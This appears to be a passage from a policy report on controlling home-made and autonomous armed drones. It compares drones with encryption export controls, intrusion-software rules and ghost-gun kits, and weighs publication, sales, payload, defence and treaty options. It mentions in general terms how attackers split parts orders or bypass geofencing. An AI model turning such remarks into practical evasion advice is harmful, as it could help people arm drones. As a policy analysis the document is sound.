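Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It has no physical bottleneck comparable to DNA. Until late 1996 the American government listed strong encryption alongside weapons and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys.

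A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle computers to try 100 billion keys an hour. He broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours, but trying every key would have taken eleven hours. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 4 × 10²³ years. The export limit therefore separated encryption that a student could break from encryption that nobody could break by trying keys.

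But foreigners could get strong encryption without an American company. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules exempted printed books, so in 1997 PGP's publisher shipped its source code to Europe on paper, where volunteers scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, companies in 35 other countries offered more than 800 products with encryption.

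The courts were moving against the controls too. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government cannot require permission to speak. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules in January 2000, before the hearing. Bernstein's case therefore never produced a binding decision, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

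Under the new rules, companies could sell strong encryption to most customers abroad after a single government review. Anyone could post open-source encryption online if they told the government where it was. Bernstein's case contributed to the change, along with other lawsuits, foreign competition and the needs of online shopping.

The controls did restrain companies for years, and foreign users of American web browsers got weak encryption by default. But the controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, and they made ordinary users less safe even after they ended. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

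### Intrusion software

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control hacking tools after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. They wrote an entry on "intrusion software", defined roughly as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract data or change how a program runs. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

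The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused the trouble. Security researchers look for flaws by writing small programs that exploit them, and then explain those programs to the company whose product is at risk. If the company is in another country, that explanation could count as a controlled export. When the American government proposed a broad version of the rule in May 2015, requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, researchers and software firms sent in hundreds of mostly critical comments. They pointed out that a firm might even need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign staff. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws, because Japan's version of the rule was legally difficult to comply with.

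The Commerce Department abandoned its proposal, and the American government renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The drafters clearly meant to target companies that sell spyware to abusive governments, but they defined what the rules covered by technique, and defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Rules on autonomy could easily repeat the mistake. Terminal guidance that follows a patch of an image works much like the tracking in a camera drone that films a cyclist. A rule on "software that tracks a moving object" would cover both, along with sports cameras and driver-assistance systems.

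### Printed and kit guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The group complied, but file-sharing sites kept copies. After years of lawsuits, the government settled with the group in 2018, and several states sued to block the settlement. The government moved the files to a different set of export rules, which still require a licence to post certain gun files.

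The licence requirement can deter identifiable companies and groups, but it cannot remove copies from other people's computers and is hard to enforce against anonymous designers abroad.

American regulators had more room to act against companies that sold parts. Federal law requires licensed makers to put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver, the main structural part. For years, firms sold kits with an unfinished frame, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) did not count as a firearm. Buyers needed no background check, and the finished "ghost gun" had no serial number, so police could not trace it. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of 'ghost guns'* (2025) reports that the number of ghost guns used in crime rose from 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. The increase may partly reflect better reporting, and the figures do not separate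 kit guns from printed ones.

In 2022 the ATF extended its rules to any kit that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that this depends on how quick, easy and efficient the conversion is, and on the expertise, equipment, further parts and money required. The ATF can also consider the tools, instructions and marketing that the seller provides, so the same piece of plastic may count as a frame when sold with a drilling guide but not when sold alone. Blocks of raw material are exempt.

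Gun makers and others sued, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people commonly call an unfinished object a weapon if its intended function is obvious. The Court decided only that the rule was lawful for some kits and left open whether it covers particular products.

The rule places the control just before assembly, the last point at which a seller is involved. Under federal law an individual may still make an unmarked gun for personal use, and someone who prints a frame at home doesn't buy a kit. The figures on ghost guns end before the rule took effect, so they show why the ATF acted but not whether the rule worked.

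### Where autonomous systems fit

The code for autonomous systems resembles encryption software, since anyone can copy much of it for free. The parts resemble gun kits, because builders buy them from many shops and assemble them at home. The payload of an armed system is usually an explosive, which most governments already license and police.

Unlike encryption software, however, drone code is not enough on its own. A downloaded encryption program protects a beginner's message as well as an expert's, but an autopilot still needs a suitable vehicle, correct settings and often images that the builder has to collect. Encryption also lasts longer. The cipher the American government adopted in 2001 still protects much of the web, whereas drone designs in Ukraine can go out of date within weeks, though they may still work where nobody has jammers.

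The history of PGP is evidence that governments can't take back what is already public. That lesson doesn't apply to private software and data that nobody has published yet, such as Ukraine's battlefield footage, so it doesn't mean governments must publish them.

Roboticists also agree less than biologists do on what to keep private. Righetti and Boulanin note that the preprint servers for biology and medicine check submissions for biosecurity risks, while the server that roboticists use has no such check. Screening makes most sense where a single paper could help someone cause mass casualties, and few robotics papers come close to that. Screening would also reduce the openness that lets researchers check one another's work.

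Gorsuch's reasoning about gun kits depended on the kit having an obvious function, so it does not apply to general-purpose drone parts. A box of motors, propellers and a flight controller is most obviously a racing drone, and many lawful buyers have no harmful use in mind. A drone also has no equivalent of the frame, a single part that the law can treat as the whole weapon. The flight controller comes closest, but the same board can steady a toy, a farm sprayer or an attack drone. A guidance module that a company advertises for hitting vehicles would be easier to classify, since an official could consider the marketing and instructions, as the ATF does.

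Payload controls do not prevent harm that needs no explosive. In December 2018, reported drone sightings shut London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 140,000 passengers. Police never found a culprit. Controls on explosives are a serious obstacle for a lone attacker but do little against insurgents and cartels that already have explosives.

Nuclear weapons and pathogens are the weakest comparisons for drones. No drone part is scarce in the way plutonium is, and China's hold on supply mainly affects bulk buyers. Suppliers of drone parts also couldn't screen orders the way DNA suppliers do. A DNA supplier can compare the ordered sequence with known dangers, but a motor supplier can't tell from an order what the motors will lift, and could check only the customer and the quantity.

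Drones differ most from pathogens and nuclear weapons in the amount of harm they do. Armed drones in Mexico have killed about one person for every three recorded attacks. These deaths justify effort by police and regulators, but not controlling every drone part as strictly as plutonium or every robotics paper as strictly as instructions for making a virus. Drones do not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill thousands needs a great many of them and as many payloads.

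## Options for regulation, weighed against the evidence

One drone usually does limited harm, so a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every dangerous builder. But it must stop or slow enough of them to justify the burden it puts on everyone else, and nearly everyone who buys a drone or downloads an autopilot is harmless. Governments and professional bodies can intervene at six points.

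| Point of control | What it acts on | Whom it could stop or slow | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Skill | Builders who need work that is not yet public | Slower and less open research |
| Sale of drones and parts | Supply | Groups that need many machines | Checks, records and loss of privacy |
| Operation | Permission | Careless and law-abiding pilots | Fees, registration and tracking |
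| Payload | Supply | Lone attackers and small cells | Very little for drone users |
| Defence | The chance that an attack succeeds | Attackers near a protected site | Jamming and mistaken interceptions |
| Treaty | Permission | States and arms makers | Limits on what armed forces may use |

### Publication

Rules on nuclear and biological research govern who may do certain work, where, and sometimes whether they may publish it. Righetti and Boulanin point out that roboticists have almost no guidance of this kind. Most technical universities don't teach dual-use risk, and nothing prompts a researcher to consider it before uploading code. Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to write their own guidance, partly to prevent clumsier government rules. They think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage.

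Under Righetti and Boulanin's method, a researcher asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Likelihood depends on the subject (software for swarms is easier to misuse than a surgical robot), how finished the work is and who can get it. Severity depends on who would be hurt, whether the harm would happen once or repeatedly, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. In their example matrix, the researcher scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores.

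| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The matrix's caption doesn't match its labels. The caption puts a score of 3 in the low band and a score of 6 in both the medium and high bands, so the ratings of four of the nine cells are uncertain. This matters because low-risk work may need no action, while high-risk work calls for drastic measures.

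Multiplying the scores is also a problem because it gives a 3 both to work that will probably help vandals and to work with a small chance of helping someone commit a massacre, which a regulator would hardly treat alike.

The matrix also measures how likely people are to misuse a piece of work, but a decision about publishing should depend on how much the work adds to what they can already do. A new free autopilot might score 6, but withholding it would prevent almost nothing, because anyone can download ArduPilot or PX4. Publishing a large set of labelled aerial images of vehicles, similar to the footage Ukraine keeps private, would remove one of the few barriers to target recognition that a download can't overcome today, even though the images might look harmless by comparison.

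After scoring the risk, researchers can accept it, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or alert colleagues and officials who are better placed to deal with it. They can reduce it by leaving out sensitive details, releasing a weaker version, or giving access only to people who prove their identity and say how they plan to use the work. DNA suppliers already ask customers for this information.

Righetti and Boulanin's plan for the whole field has four parts. Universities would teach dual-use risk in ordinary robotics courses. Funders, journals and conferences would reward risk assessments and sometimes require them. The field would sort research into risk levels, screen the riskier papers and keep a record of real cases of misuse. Roboticists would also agree on red lines, or uses they refuse to support. The plan relies more on professional habits than on law, and Righetti and Boulanin stress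 that they are not asking for more regulation.

Screening is still worth keeping, but it should focus narrowly on new, ready-to-use models and data, because much of the useful code is already public and, like PGP, cannot be recalled.

Openness can also make software safer. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins were slightly slow and discovered a backdoor, or secret means of access, that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool distributed with Linux. He was outside the project, but he could trace the cause because the code was available to him. Righetti and Boulanin cite the case as a danger of open software, but closing robot software would hide its flaws from volunteers like this engineer as well as from attackers. Most users of ROS, the free robotics toolkit, already admit that they don't invest enough in cybersecurity.

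Screening could harm research too. Righetti and Boulanin worry that laboratories, companies or governments would use it as an excuse to keep their work to themselves, and they want clear rules to prevent this. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that developing autonomous weapons threatens the free exchange of ideas. If they are right, robotics could become less open even without screening, because armies will want to keep useful results from their rivals.

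Some developers have already tried to set red lines. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots, and Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm its robots. A company can enforce such a ban by refusing updates or suing, but developers of free software have much less leverage. ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct against knowingly helping anyone arm a system that runs it, yet Ukraine's security service used the software to attack Russian bombers. A licence that banned armed use wouldn't meet the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular uses.

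Some of the know-how is in videos rather than papers. Costa wants the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which large technology companies founded, to develop better ways of reporting and moderating content on arming drones. She also suggests that governments assess their readiness with a questionnaire like the one the UN's disarmament research institute wrote for home-made bombs. Removing such videos would cost little and might put off casual imitators. It would probably do less against organised groups, which can circulate manuals privately. The Islamic State still sent trainers to Africa after publishing its own manuals.

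### Sellers and buyers

Russell would control the machines instead of the code. He cites as models the limits on how much uranium a person may own and the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. He wants drone makers to verify their customers, limit where drones can fly and build in hardware kill switches. He also wants intelligence agencies to watch for people who stockpile parts or set up assembly lines.

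Russell sees no obvious way to stop small numbers of home-made weapons. He expected these weapons, piloted or not, to raise casualties in the worst attacks from tens to hundreds, while a swarm could cause tens of thousands. He pointed out that purpose-built chips could shrink such weapons to a few centimetres, so a million would fit in a shipping container.

Requiring shops to report bulk orders would make large purchases slower or more complicated, but buyers could avoid being reported by splitting their orders. Someone who wants 1,000 quadcopters needs 4,000 motors. If every shop had to report buyers of more than 200 motors a month, that person could use 20 shops for a month or one shop for 20 months. The Islamic State bought from at least 16 companies, so splitting orders is realistic. To detect this, authorities would have to combine sales records from many shops and countries, which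 means keeping a database of what hobbyists buy.

A reporting threshold would also miss the attacks that are happening now. If each of Colombia's 333 drone attacks in 2025 used three drones, the attackers needed about 1,000 drones that year, or 83 a month across several groups, too few for any single seller to notice. Still, a high threshold would affect few lawful buyers, mainly farms, drone makers and companies that put on light shows with thousands of drones, and they could register once. Bulk reporting would therefore be a low-burden precaution against a kind of attack nobody has yet carried out.

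The case for checking customers who buy a single drone is much weaker. Buyers can avoid the checks by using a friend's name or buying second-hand, and almost all the people checked would be ordinary buyers such as photographers, farmers and parents. A seller also can't learn much from a name unless officials have already identified that person as a threat.

Flight limits set by manufacturers work after the sale, so they once looked like a better answer. For years, DJI's geofencing software compared a drone's satellite position with a map and prevented takeoff in certain restricted areas unless the owner unlocked them. DJI removed these limits in the United States in January 2025, a year after doing so in much of Europe. Its app now displays the aviation authority's restricted areas and warns pilots, who can dismiss the warning and fly. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for a flight,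 and American law didn't require the limits.

The change removed a safeguard against careless pilots, who far outnumber attackers. It made less difference to determined attackers. Righetti and Boulanin note that armed groups such as the Islamic State were already using open-source software to get around no-fly zones. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DJI warned of a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in prohibited areas and switches off their identification signal. A drone built from separate parts has no geofencing unless its builder adds it. Governments could make geofencing compulsory, as Russell suggests, but this would mostly improve safety around airports.

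Whoever controls a kill switch could misuse it. American officials restricted foreign drones partly because they feared interference from abroad, and a switch that let a Chinese manufacturer disable its drones remotely would allow such interference. Hackers might also find a way to use the switch.

Russell's more practical suggestion is that arms makers keep the computer on a piloted weapon separate from the part that fires it, so that nobody could make the weapon autonomous with a software change alone. This would not burden civilian users, and it would matter more as armed groups capture or buy more finished weapons.

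### Operation

Most aviation authorities regulate the person who flies the drone. In the United States, owners must register drones over 250 grams, and lighter ones if they fly them for work. The European Union requires registration for drones of 250 grams or more, and for lighter ones that have a camera and are not toys.

American rules require registered drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio, along with the position of the pilot or the take-off point, so that police nearby can find the person responsible. The rules exempt people who build their own drones for fun or education from the manufacturing standard, but they must attach a broadcasting module or fly at an approved site. Britain introduced a similar requirement in January 2026 for drones with an official class mark and gave privately built ones until 2028. These rules therefore reach home builders last, or rely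 on them to install the equipment themselves.

An attacker will leave a drone's identification module off, but identification still helps the police separate ordinary pilots from the rest. Suppose 100 drones fly near a stadium in a month and 95 broadcast their identity. Officers can phone those 95 pilots and concentrate on the other five, most of whom will turn out to be careless. This works only if officers have receivers and time to use them. Pilots have to pay a small fee, buy a module if their drone lacks one, and give up some privacy, since anyone with a suitable phone app can often see where they are standing.

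Liability rules give people a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Germany requires drone owners to carry liability insurance. Insurers can charge more for drones with poor safety records, which encourages testing without requiring an official to set a passing standard. This approach suits delivery and driverless taxi companies because they have money to lose. It does not deter bombers, who don't intend to be found or to pay.

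Open-source developers are a difficult case for liability. Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for defects that injure people. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for resulting defects. This makes the business that chose the code and could test it responsible, rather than the volunteers who wrote it. The exemption may be harder to apply to a firm like comma.ai, which sells a device and lets customers install the driving software themselves.

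### Payload

To kill people with a small drone, an attacker usually needs something dangerous for it to carry. American federal law requires a licence or permit to acquire explosives. European sellers must report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours. A 2018 American law requires official permission to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon.

Two of the American plots support focusing regulation on explosives. The man who planned to attack the Pentagon in 2011 and the man accused of planning to attack a Nashville power station in 2024 both turned to undercover FBI agents for explosives. Either could have bought a suitable aircraft without attracting attention, but looking for explosives brought them into contact with people who might report them or who already worked for the police. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and plotters who got explosives elsewhere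 would be missing from the sample.

Payload rules offer the most benefit relative to their burden for stopping lone attackers. Farmers, film-makers and robotics students don't need bombs, so strict enforcement barely affects them. The same rules prevent attacks that don't involve drones. Regulators can apply them without defining autonomy or judging whether a circuit board is meant for a toy or a weapon.

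They are weaker where insurgents already have explosives or the state has lost control of its stocks, so they protect peaceful countries from amateurs better than they protect Colombia from its armed groups.

### Defence

Counter-drone measures work the same way whether an attacker built the drone with free code, bought it ready-made or got it from a government. Defenders detect a drone by radar, sound, camera or its radio signals, decide whether it is a threat, and then jam it, take control of it or bring it down. This requires no control over designs or parts, which makes defence attractive to anyone who thinks it is too late for prevention.

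Jamming has worked well against simple piloted drones, such as the Islamic State's, but it does little against drones that are controlled through fibre-optic cable, follow stored positions or use software to finish their attack. If armed groups reach higher levels of autonomy, many of the jammers that cities are buying now will become much less useful.

Physical interception still works on such drones, but it can cost far more than the attack, as it did for the US Navy in the Red Sea. Cheap interceptor drones, which Ukraine has developed, narrow the cost gap, but they need trained crews in the right place when the attack comes.

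In a peaceful country, the main limit on defences is how many sites they can cover. If a basic system cost $100,000 a site, equipping the roughly 130,000 schools in the United States would cost about $13 billion, not counting operators' pay, and an attacker could still choose another target. The figures are illustrative, but they show why governments concentrate defences on airports, prisons, power stations and large events.

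Defence can also harm bystanders. Jamming can disrupt emergency radio or the satellite navigation of passing aircraft, and a downed drone can fall on people below. American law treats drones as aircraft and long allowed only a few federal agencies to disable them. In December 2025, Congress extended that power to trained state and local police. More officers can now respond in time, but this also raises the risk that one will mistake a news crew's drone for a threat. Remote identification helps because officers can check a drone's identity before acting.

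### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2019 they agreed on some general principles, and in September 2026 their expert group adopted a final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the report set out elements of a possible agreement but did not decide the agreement's legal nature.

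On 21 November the members agreed to two more years of work. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed immediate negotiations on a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened in the final hours. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,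 but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the text fell short of the binding rules many countries wanted.

States disagree about whether new law is needed. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most governments at the conference replied that those laws were not written for machines that choose targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026), while the Swiss hosts called the result a significant step forward.

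SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support for two tiers of rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, and restrict all others. They haven't agreed on which weapons and uses belong in each tier.

The working definition limits what any agreement would cover. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This corresponds to step 4 of the autonomy scale. The definition excludes ordinary terminal guidance if a person has selected the target. Whether it includes the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be open to dispute, because people and software reportedly each made part of the choice of target.

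The drones used in all the well-documented attacks by armed groups and individuals also fall outside the definition, because they were piloted or flew to stored positions. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prohibited them. It would apply to home-made autonomous weapons that might appear later, but it would bind governments, which would then have to pass criminal laws against private builders, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had to do. Most countries can already prosecute someone who arms a drone with explosives, so a new offence would add little unless it let police act earlier, when a suspect had written the software but had no weapon.

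A treaty could do more about the finished weapons that RUSI expects to spread. Russell argues that stopping groups from building autonomous weapons is pointless if they can get them from a manufacturer, so he wants a ban on manufacture as well as use. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2022), a law article from the University of Amsterdam, also starts with a group's likely suppliers and transport routes. This focus on suppliers fits the evidence, since the Houthis owe their long-range drones to Iran rather than to downloaded code.

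Such a treaty would work only if the supplying governments joined and obeyed it. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997 and got a strong treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members' companies from selling them to armed groups, but it would not bind sponsor governments that stayed out.
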